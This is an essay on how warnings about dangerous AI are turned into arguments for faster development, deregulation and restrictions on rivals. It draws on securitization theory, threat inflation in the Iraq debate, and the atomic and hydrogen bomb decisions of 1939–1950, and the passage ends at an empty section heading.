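# How Warnings About Dangerous AI Become Arguments for Speed, Deregulation and Restrictions on Rivals

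## How a warning becomes a demand for emergency action

A warning about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is a public claim that an AI system can do serious harm, or soon will be able to. Researchers, company executives, officials and campaigners issue these warnings. Many rest on a *dangerous capability demonstration*, which is a test, report or incident offered as evidence that an AI system can do serious harm, for example by hacking. The people who give the warnings often want restraint, such as slower development, outside testing or legal limits. Between 2024 and 2026, however, politicians, companies and commentators also used warnings about AI to argue for building it faster, removing the rules on it and shutting competitors out. People had used earlier warnings about nuclear weapons, missiles and biological weapons to argue for very different policies too, and scholars of international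 relations have spent three decades studying how a claim about danger wins support for emergency measures.

Suppose a laboratory reports that its newest model broke into a hospital's computer system during a test, with no human help. One legislator wants to forbid the release of any such model. Another expects a foreign laboratory to match the result within a year and wants public money to help domestic laboratories get further ahead. A governor's critic says state safety laws are slowing domestic laboratories down and asks Congress to override them, which American lawyers call *preemption*. A trade official wants to keep advanced chips from the foreign laboratory through *export controls*, which are government limits on which foreign persons or countries may receive a technology. All four believe the report, and they may even agree about how much damage such a model could do.

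They disagree about things that the test did not measure. A halt at home lowers the danger only if other developers stop too, or are far enough behind. The *race argument* for a sprint is that because the technology is dangerous and a rival will build it, one's own side must build it first. This holds only if the rival will go ahead whatever happens, arriving first gives protection, and a hurried domestic version is less dangerous than the rival's. The case for preemption assumes that the delay caused by the state laws does more harm than the laws prevent. Export controls help only if the rival cannot get around them. A break-in at a test hospital is not evidence for any of these claims. Whether a threat is real, whether someone has exaggerated it, and whether the proposed remedy follows from it are therefore separate judgements. A remedy for a real threat can still make things worse, and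 some remedies would be sensible even without the exaggeration used to promote them.

Three outcomes conflict with the restraint that many people who warn about dangerous AI want. Speed means faster development, usually with public money or official backing. Deregulation means repealing, delaying or preempting rules. Restrictions on rivals are measures that hold back a competitor, foreign or domestic, such as export controls or a ban on its products.

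### Securitization

The best-known theory of how warnings lead to emergency measures comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) is the fullest statement of the Copenhagen School's approach. They argued that no issue is inherently a security issue. In most countries, road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, yet governments leave road deaths to engineers and traffic police and respond to terrorism with surveillance and special powers. They attributed the difference to *securitization*, a political process in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and others accept that it justifies measures outside normal politics.

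A speaker, called the *securitizing actor*, claims that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, such as a nation, a culture or all of humanity. The speaker says that delay will be fatal and proposes extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending, the suspension of ordinary rules, or force. Together, the warning and the proposal are a *securitizing move*. The move succeeds only if an *audience* accepts it, meaning the people whose agreement the speaker needs, such as officials, legislators or voters. In Buzan and Wæver's later wording, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, acceptance enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures to deal with the threat".

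In the hospital example, the securitizing move comes after the laboratory's report, when a senator says that the country cannot survive an enemy armed with such a model and that Congress must fund a crash programme. If Congress votes the money and waives the usual procedures, the move has succeeded, but this does not show that the senator was right. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that calling an issue securitized means that people were persuaded it threatens survival, whether or not it does.

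Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three conditions that help a move succeed. The first is that the claim follows the plot of a security story, with a mortal threat, a point of no return and a possible escape. The second is the speaker's standing. A defence minister can persuade an audience far more easily than a graduate student can. The third concerns the threat itself. It is easier to present something as deadly if the audience can point to an object it already fears, such as tanks on a border. A capability demonstration probably matters most for this third condition, because it gives the audience an event rather than a forecast. It can also raise the standing of whoever ran the test.

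Critics identified early on a tension in the theory over whether a security claim needs an audience's agreement. Wæver borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action by being said. A person who says "I promise" has thereby promised. If calling something a matter of security works the same way, saying it is enough. But the theory also requires an audience to accept the claim. Stritzel found several internal tensions of this kind in the framework and thought its terms were often too vague.

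In "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005), the political scientist Thierry Balzacq gave the audience the central role. He treated securitization as strategic persuasion, whose success depends on what the audience already believes and fears, when the speaker makes the claim, and the relative power of speaker and listener. The same warning about enemy saboteurs can fail in a quiet year and succeed the week after an attack. Balzacq also separated two kinds of support. A legislature or other body with formal authority can give a mandate, while the wider public can give only moral backing, and a speaker may get one without the other. He also held that some dangers exist whatever anyone says about them, a view that was hard to express under stricter readings of the theory.

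Balzacq's version fits the history of warnings better because it explains how the same demonstration can lead one audience to stop work and another to speed it up. But because it attributes every outcome to context, it explains a success easily afterwards and predicts little beforehand. In an essay on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, scholars who had drawn on securitization theory in their own work called its basic claims powerful but complained that it remained underdeveloped and took an apolitical approach to rhetoric. Wæver declined to theorise why anyone securitizes an issue. That is a large gap for a study of who uses warnings and who gains from them, and the literature on threat inflation fills part of it.

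A warning can also succeed without creating an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on earlier scholarship, separate language about threats, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from language about risks, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. A third possibility is normal politics, in which people weigh an issue against other goods. They coded twenty-five American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The code "regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". Part of the difference arises because "risk" was more common, appearing 1,135 times against 255 for "adversary", but regulation still turned up about fifteen times as often per mention of risk as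 per mention of an adversary. Twenty-five selected texts cannot establish how Americans in general talk about AI, and the counts do not show that naming an adversary makes people stop discussing rules. But they suggest that the two vocabularies seldom appear together, so a writer who moves a warning from one to the other also changes which remedies people consider.

### Humanity or the nation

The choice of referent object has a similar effect. If the nation is in danger, the threat is usually a rival state, and arms, secrecy and a lead over the rival seem to be the right response. This is *national securitization*. If humanity is in danger, the threat can be the technology itself, and inspection, treaties and mutual restraint seem to fit better. Buzan and Wæver called securitization on a scale above the single state *macrosecuritization*. Many scientists attempted this for the atomic bomb,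 with all of humanity as the referent object, and some AI researchers are attempting it now.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on the contest between these two framings and defended it at the University of Toronto in 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023). The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)* summarizes his argument that no world authority can declare an emergency on behalf of humanity and act on it, so emergency action depends on agreement among the great powers. In his account, people within each great power who present the danger as a threat to humanity compete with those who present it as a matter of national survival. The great powers have room to agree on extraordinary measures if the humanity framing prevails. If the national framing prevails instead, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat" and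 each state puts its own power first.

Sears thought that which framing prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power among states is, what domestic advocates want and how much power they have over the officials they are trying to persuade, and what political leaders believe about the threat. His thesis does not require anyone to refute the original warning. For example, a general can agree with a physicist about how destructive a bomb would be and see that as a reason to have one.

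To test the idea, Sears surveyed about ten episodes in which someone had presented a danger as a threat to all humanity, including the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming and the loss of biodiversity. He then studied three closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The comparison is stronger for including the biological weapons treaty, which was at least a partial success, alongside the failure of atomic control.

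It also has limits. Three close cases are few for three explanatory factors, and the AI case has not ended, so nobody can yet say which outcome the theory has to explain. The episodes also differ in military value, which could explain the results without reference to framing. The atomic bomb gave countries a military edge, while the gases that damaged the ozone layer did not. Perhaps states cooperate when a dangerous thing is worth little to them, and whether they talk of humanity or the nation follows from that calculation. Rivalry may also produce both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the framing would change little. Sears's first factor, the distribution of power, allows for this reading.

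Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a process in which a credible speaker presents something as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way out, but states then do too little to reduce the danger. Some people who apply Sears's thesis to AI also mistakenly conclude that the national framing is dangerous by definition, because it leads to macrosecuritization failure and such failure by definition leaves the danger in place. The definition only names cases in which the danger persists. Finding out whether the national framing makes it persist requires comparing what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise, and the answer could differ from case to case. Ordinary regulation might reduce the risk even if macrosecuritization fails, and a government that fears theft by a rival might guard a dangerous technology more closely, which could make everyone somewhat safer.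 The defensible version of Sears's claim is that, in several important historical cases, the national framing won and the measures that followed either failed to remove the danger or added to it.

Other scholars explain the same failures differently. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov examined the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They concluded that policy makers who work within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, coming to see them as permanent conditions even when the warner presents them as emergencies. On this account, officials can fail to act even without a rival to dissuade them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, focuses on what happens afterwards, when states that have adopted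 an existentially dangerous technology come to rely on it and cannot easily give it up. Both explanations are compatible with Sears's, but they put less weight on rivalry at the moment of decision.

Appeals to humanity as a whole can also serve particular interests. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) replied to an article in which Sears had proposed the survival of humankind as the basis of security policy. They argued that speaking for humanity is itself a securitizing move. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs and which emergency powers will secure it, and the likely candidates are the states and institutions that are already strongest. They feared that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". As an example of where this could lead, they cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", a discussion of civilisation-ending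 technologies that considers pervasive planetary surveillance as a possible remedy. Similarly, a company or government that says it must control the most capable AI systems for everyone's sake is also making a claim to power, which can serve its own interests even if its concern for humanity is sincere.

Hobson and Corry do not show that a humanity framing has to end this way, and the alternative they leave is rather vague. But their work does show that one cannot tell good uses of a warning from bad ones by checking whether the speaker mentions the nation or the species.

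### Threat inflation and honest error

*Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. A warning should be judged against the evidence available at the time, so a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of disaster has not inflated the threat merely because the disaster doesn't happen. People who warn about new technologies work with poor evidence almost by definition, and some of them will be wrong in good faith.

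*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) proposes four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution. The first is making claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. The second is assuming the worst case on a series of largely unrelated factual questions, when an honest analyst would expect some of the answers to be reassuring. The third is holding comforting evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence, and the fourth is circular reasoning. The paper is about the American debate of 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq. In its example of circular reasoning, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

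The same debate included both honest error and inflation. Before UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, many independent experts thought it likely that the country had active chemical or biological weapons programmes. They were probably wrong. David Kay, who had led the American search for the weapons, said in January 2004 that he did not think they had existed. But the experts' belief was reasonable, because Iraq had possessed such weapons before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years, and they stated it as a likelihood. Senior officials in President George W. Bush's administration made much the same mistake about Iraq, but they also misstated the evidence by presenting a likelihood as something they knew. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told a television audience that he knew where the weapons were.

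Kaufmann's first sign is the weakest of the four when applied to AI, because experts disagree so widely about future systems that almost any claim is plausible to some of them. The other three work better. A reader can check whether a speaker demands laboratory proof that a model is dangerous but accepts rumours about a rival's progress, or the reverse. A reader can also look for circular reasoning, such as the argument that a rival must be racing because the technology will be decisive, and that the technology must be decisive because the rival is racing.

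A warning can inflate a threat even if every statement in it is true. A chapter on American threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that generally favours a less interventionist foreign policy, gives the example of a beginner on a gentle ski slope in New Hampshire. Someone warns the skier about avalanches and tells true stories about people buried in the Canadian Rockies, but doesn't mention how likely an avalanche is on that slope. Probability is also easy to leave out when describing a demonstration of what an AI system can do. A test shows that the system can do something under certain conditions, but seldom how often it would do so outside the laboratory or how well the defences would hold.

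### Why public debate fails to correct it

Kaufmann asked why democratic debate had not exposed exaggerated claims about Iraq, when much of the contrary evidence was available before the war. In theory, voters have reason to listen to critics because they pay for wars and emergency programmes, and bad claims should lose out in open debate. Two of Kaufmann's answers concern the position of the government.

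The White House could choose which secret information to release. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise force, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons and withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes cited as key evidence of a nuclear weapons programme were not for nuclear use. Intelligence analysts could publicly dispute the administration's account only by leaking, at some risk to their careers, and the public gives a leak less weight than an official statement. The dissents became public in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

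The president's office also had authority that no critic could match. When the International Atomic Energy Agency found no active nuclear programme in Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney said the agency's director was wrong and its record on Iraq was poor. Kaufmann writes that the agency's record was better than that of its more alarmist critics. Yet in a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52 per cent to 36 that they would trust the administration over international inspectors. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003.

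Less obviously, authority also let the administration change what the debate was about. For years the question had been whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the Middle East, and most experts thought it could. Officials did not try very hard to overturn that view, and instead raised the question of whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans directly. Few people had settled opinions on this, and few politicians wanted to sound unconcerned about it. Many who had favoured containment then supported war. Kaufmann took the mechanism from the political scientist William Riker, who had built on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. A faction that keeps losing on one issue can win by making another issue dominant, if the new issue splits the old majority. This can work even when people see what is going on, because once they agree that the new issue matters more,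 they have to vote on it.

The race argument works the same way. A majority may well favor caution in developing a dangerous technology, but people who favor caution disagree about whether their own country or its rival should have it first. The evidence of danger makes that question feel more pressing.

Kaufmann added that the press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to act as a check, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis. Only the last of his five factors was specific to the time, so he expected similar failures in future. As he acknowledged, that is a lot to conclude from one case. The case itself is also disputed, and *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) sets out competing explanations of how the debate went wrong. The point about secrecy seems to carry over to AI, with a company in the role of the White House.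 A company that tests an unreleased model controls the information about it, and outsiders can neither confirm an alarming result nor check a reassuring one without its cooperation.

The Cato Institute chapter looks beyond Kaufmann's case of one government that wanted one war, to the interests that keep threats exaggerated whoever is in office. Starting from the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action, it argues that learning about a distant danger takes time, and a taxpayer who loses a few dollars to an unnecessary weapons programme has no reason to study missiles. The people who build the missiles, command them or represent the district with the factory have strong reasons to. They gather the information, hire the experts and supply the arguments, so the public hears about a threat mostly from people who would benefit from a response to it.

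The theory gives a rough prediction of how a government will respond to an AI warning, based on who pays for each possible response and who profits. If the benefits go to a few and the costs are spread over everyone, as with subsidies for domestic developers, it predicts expensive and aggressive policy. If a few bear the costs and everyone benefits, it predicts little action. Compulsory safety tests fit this case, since developers pay for them and the public is protected. If nobody in particular gains or loses, it predicts indifference. If both costs and benefits fall heavily on organised groups, it predicts a fight between them that produces a more balanced response. Export controls probably fit this last case, because chip makers lose sales while their foreign customers' competitors gain. A ban on a small foreign company's products may meet less resistance, because the company that bears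 the cost has few supporters in the legislature.

The theory also predicts that states will be slow to recognise new threats. Organisations keep emphasising the threats they exist to meet and neglect new ones that would force them to reorganise, so a state can exaggerate old dangers while underrating a new one. The literature on threat inflation therefore does not by itself justify dismissing warnings about AI.

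The chapter cautions that people often act against their organisation's interests, and an interest in a conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is false. Its account of industry also fits AI poorly. It observes that defence contractors mostly leave warnings to officers, politicians and the experts they fund, because a weapons maker who warns of war is too obviously biased to persuade anyone. AI developers, by contrast, have been among the most prominent people warning about AI. Because the danger they describe comes from their own product, their warnings look like admissions against interest, which makes them more credible. The warnings may also advertise how powerful the product is. The theory of concentrated interests does not predict which effect is larger.

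### Capture of a warning

*Capture of a warning* is the use of a warning to win a measure that the warning's author did not seek, or that increases the danger. It resembles *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern, and the two can occur together. If an established AI company cites a researcher's warning to obtain a licensing system that only large companies can afford, it has captured the rule, and also the warning if the researcher wanted something else. Unlike regulatory capture, capture of a warning can end with no rules at all, and it may benefit a ministry, an army, an investor or a politician whom nobody was proposing to regulate.

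A captured warning can be true. The person using it often needs it to be true, or at least to seem true, because the danger makes action urgent. The second half of the definition, that the measure increases the danger, is harder to apply because people often disagree about whether it does. Someone who believes the race argument thinks that speed reduces the danger, and it would be unfair to call that belief capture without further argument. Anyone making the charge needs evidence about what the measure did, or at least a reason to expect harm that does not already assume the measure is harmful.

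It also matters who uses the warning, and sometimes it is the person who gave it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a 2024 essay about the dangers of superhuman AI and called for an American national effort to build it first. Since he was using his own warning, the questions are whether his remedy fits the danger he described and whether he stood to gain. A cruder example comes from the Iraq debate, in which the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that would benefit from Saddam Hussein's fall, supplied defectors whose stories lay behind two of the administration's main claims, and the United States government was paying for the stories.

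Sometimes an ally who shares the warner's alarm, and perhaps part of the programme, uses the warning to reach an audience or support a conclusion that the warner did not have in mind. A scientist may want laboratories to guard a dangerous model against theft, and a senator who agrees may use this to argue for secrecy that also shuts out independent inspectors. The change can be gradual, and the warner may go along with it in return for influence. It often shows in the referent object (the thing said to be threatened), which can easily shift from humanity in the scientist's paper to the nation in the senator's speech.

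Opponents of the critics can also use their warning. They accept the evidence of danger but argue that, because the technology is as powerful as the critics say, the country cannot accept the critics' rules. American officials used the testimony of Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995, in a similar way. They cited what he had told UN investigators about Iraq's deception of inspectors, but left out his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war. In public, his testimony therefore appeared to support an invasion, although his full account weakened the case for one.

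In practice a single warning can pass through all of these hands within a few weeks, and its wording may barely change on the way. Seven questions help to keep track of it:

1. Who gave the warning, and on what evidence? A reproducible test, a secret estimate and an informed guess deserve different degrees of trust, whatever the rank of the speaker.
2. Who or what did the warner say was in danger? The answer may be a nation, a company's customers or all of humanity, and later users may substitute one for another.
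3. Who used the warning? It may have been the warner, an ally or an opponent.
4. What did they ask for? The request may be for restraint, for speed, for deregulation or for restrictions on a rival, and one speaker may ask for several of these at once.
5. What did governments and companies then do? A speech that moved no audience is a securitizing move and nothing more, and a measure that officials had already planned may owe little to the warning.
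6. Who gained? Money, votes, authority and relief from regulation all count, though a gain does not prove a motive.
7. How real was the threat? This calls for two answers, one from the evidence available at the time and one from what came to light later, since only the first can show whether anyone inflated it.

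## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: warnings that led to weapons programmes, 1939–1950

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In the winter of 1938–39 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom, and other physicists soon realized that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb first and asked Albert Einstein to help him warn President Franklin Roosevelt.

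Their letter of 2 August 1939, printed in full in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, is more cautious than its reputation. Einstein thought a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future, but he called a bomb only "conceivable". He thought one carried by boat might destroy a port, but that it would perhaps be too heavy for an aeroplane. His evidence about Germany came at the end and was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein did not ask the government to build a bomb, but he asked for someone to keep it in touch with the physicists, for attention to the supply of ore, and for faster experiments, partly funded by private donors.

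Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," Roosevelt told him, in the version given by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), provided $6,000 for research. The Department of Energy says he took this first step because of the risk of letting Hitler alone have such bombs.

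### From the letter to the Manhattan Project

For almost two years the committee produced mainly reports. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The stronger push came from Britain. In March 1940 two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon, and that the best reply to a German bomb was a threat to use another. They concluded, much as the modern race argument does, that Britain should start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

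A British committee code-named MAUD took up their work, agreed that a bomb was practical, and sent its report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, put it in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had answered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts that he eventually got the message to Vannevar Bush, who directed Roosevelt's wartime science office. Bush briefed the president on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to go as fast as possible with research but to come back before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Then Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942 the programme had plenty of money, and its leaders feared that they were behind Germany.

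Historians and museums disagree about how much the 1939 letter contributed to this. The National Museum calls it vital. Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission and the Uranium Committee did not produce the Manhattan Project. The timing supports Wellerstein's view. But the fear behind the letter is much harder to discount. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project.

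The government used Einstein's warning again after dropping the bomb. Wellerstein notes that officials slipped the letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of the project. It was harder for anyone else to object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. Einstein himself later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

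### What Germany decided

Germany did have a programme. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, describes how the German army brought leading nuclear physicists together on 16 September 1939 to plan research on uranium. Einstein had already signed the letter, but Roosevelt had not yet seen it. The army became less willing to support the work two years later, when the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled and the economy was under strain. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, who oversaw the work, told the institutes that he could justify it only if an application in the foreseeable future was certain. On 16 December the army decided to cut its funding and hand control to a civilian council. On the same day in Washington, Vice President Henry Wallace convened the meeting that approved Bush's plans for the expanded American effort.

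The German physicists now needed political support, partly to avoid being sent to the front. On 26 February 1942, Werner Heisenberg addressed senior research officials in a talk later translated as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. He told them that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force" and that American researchers seemed to be putting considerable effort into obtaining it. In an article for the Deutsches Museum, Walker writes that Heisenberg successfully argued for continued research because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. American physicists were also citing their German counterparts to get money.

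Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June, and accounts of the outcome differ. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay mainly for people who work on AI, Haydn Belfield writes that Hitler decided against a bomb programme that month because it would have taken three or four years, Germany needed the men and materials elsewhere, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* also dates the end of the idea to this meeting, and attributes it to Heisenberg's scepticism. In Walker's account, the outcome was less like a decision. The army had already judged that the research could not affect the war, Speer then strongly supported the research, and Germany never built the factories needed to turn it into a weapon. In 1945,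 while interned in England and secretly recorded, Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 men.

Walker considers the American and German projects comparable, with similar results, until the summer of 1942. If he is right, American fears in 1941 were not far off. The projects diverged after that mostly because the United States invested massively and Germany did not, and an outsider would have found it hard to see that Germany had not done the same.

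### Why the work went on

American officials had little reliable intelligence about the German effort until late in the war, according to notes in the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. One claim is that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for Britain, reported in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb, but a conference abstract, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, describes the evidence for this claim as thin. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a scientific intelligence team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found what he later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" in Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his remark that this was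 eight months before the first American test.

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. In his memoir, *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he was writing some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood 2009) quotes his explanation that he stayed on because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He resigned when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Belfield quotes a statement that he was the only scientist to leave for this reason.

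Rotblat also described why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. In his view, the majority were content to let others decide. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had confronted Rotblat, through a colleague, with a file of spying allegations against him. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Belfield repeats a harsher version, in which officials threatened Rotblat with deportation. Rotblat does not mention such a threat in his own account of leaving.

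Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes the project's gradual shift from a deterrent against Germany to a first-strike weapon for use on Japan. He thinks this explains why Szilard, who had urged the work in 1939, opposed the use of the bomb in 1945. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, many of the scientists had begun to worry less about a German bomb and more about a postwar arms race after the war turned in the Allies' favour in 1943.

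In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, put this second fear in writing. The Franck Report warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then collected about seventy signatures for a petition to President Harry Truman, who never received it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

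Szilard had standing and good evidence for both warnings. In 1939 he warned a government about an enemy, and the remedy gave that government more power. His 1945 warning was about everyone, including that government, and the remedy was to hold back a weapon that had already cost about two billion dollars.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some officials wanted to respond with a "super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion would set off a much larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee physicist, had been promoting the idea since 1942. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the weapon.

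Eight of the nine advisers met at the end of October under Oppenheimer's chairmanship, and none endorsed the proposal. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of success within five years, though nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding cheap deuterium could make the explosion as large as the means of carrying the bomb allowed. The members expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, with damage over hundreds of square miles. They did not oppose nuclear arms in general, and in the same report they asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and suggested that the country might need more plants for making bomb material.

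Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the super. They thought that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that the United States could set an example by refusing it and so place some limit on war. They did not accept the possibility of a Soviet super as a reason to build one. They thought the Soviets were not certain to have the weapon within a decade, and that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets did use one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for retaliation.

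Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, used even stronger language, calling the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to an invitation to other countries to make the same pledge. They argued that even without inspectors, other countries would probably detect an advanced programme, since it would have to run tests. American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

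The majority described the super as "in a totally different category" from the atomic bomb, but also held that atomic bombs would be comparably effective in reply to it. These claims are in tension, but both can be true, because a bigger bomb adds little to the threat from a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities, even though it would kill many more people. Reconciling the claims takes some explaining, however, and the first is far easier to remember than the second.

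Supporters of the hydrogen bomb used the warning about its destructiveness to argue for building it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Truman in November 1949 that it was unwise to renounce a weapon an enemy could be expected to possess, and that moral objections would not deter a government of atheists. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first, but that the country had a chance of saving itself if the Americans did. Teller pressed the same case in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, did not ask for a crash programme, but they called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and thought it foolish to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another. None of these supporters needed to dispute how destructive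 the bomb would be, because its destructiveness made a Soviet monopoly look more dangerous. Oppenheimer's committee had warned of a danger to mankind, but the bomb's supporters mostly stressed the danger to the United States.

The commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb programme. Truman gave the question to the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, and met them on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes by later accounts. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work on it would continue. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to Moscow, Truman approved a much larger effort.

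Several people gained from the decision. Teller got a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in 1952. Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953. The following year, it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. This doesn't show that Teller or Strauss was insincere, and they turned out to be right on the main factual question.

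### Whether restraint would have held

Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb began before Truman's decision. Physicists had been studying one since about 1946, and in 1948 the government set up a special group that included the young Andrei Sakharov. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that drew partly on fusion in August 1953, and a true superbomb in November 1955. Oppenheimer's majority had thought it uncertain that the Soviets would have such a bomb within a decade, and they took well under that. Sakharov, who later became a leading dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way.

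That is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker evidence on whether the United States had to go first. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it could have waited at little risk. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, somewhat more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953, and it could have started on the super once a Soviet test showed the need. York knew how quickly each side would work, which nobody did in 1950, but the argument about retaliation still holds up rather well.

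Fermi and Rabi's proposal is harder to judge because the government never made the offer. Stalin would probably have refused or cheated. If he had cheated, however, he would have had to test a hydrogen bomb eventually, and the United States would then have faced a Soviet prototype with a large atomic arsenal already in hand. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb. Knowing that they could did not settle whether they would agree to a test ban, or how much harm a late American start would do.

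### Belfield's lessons

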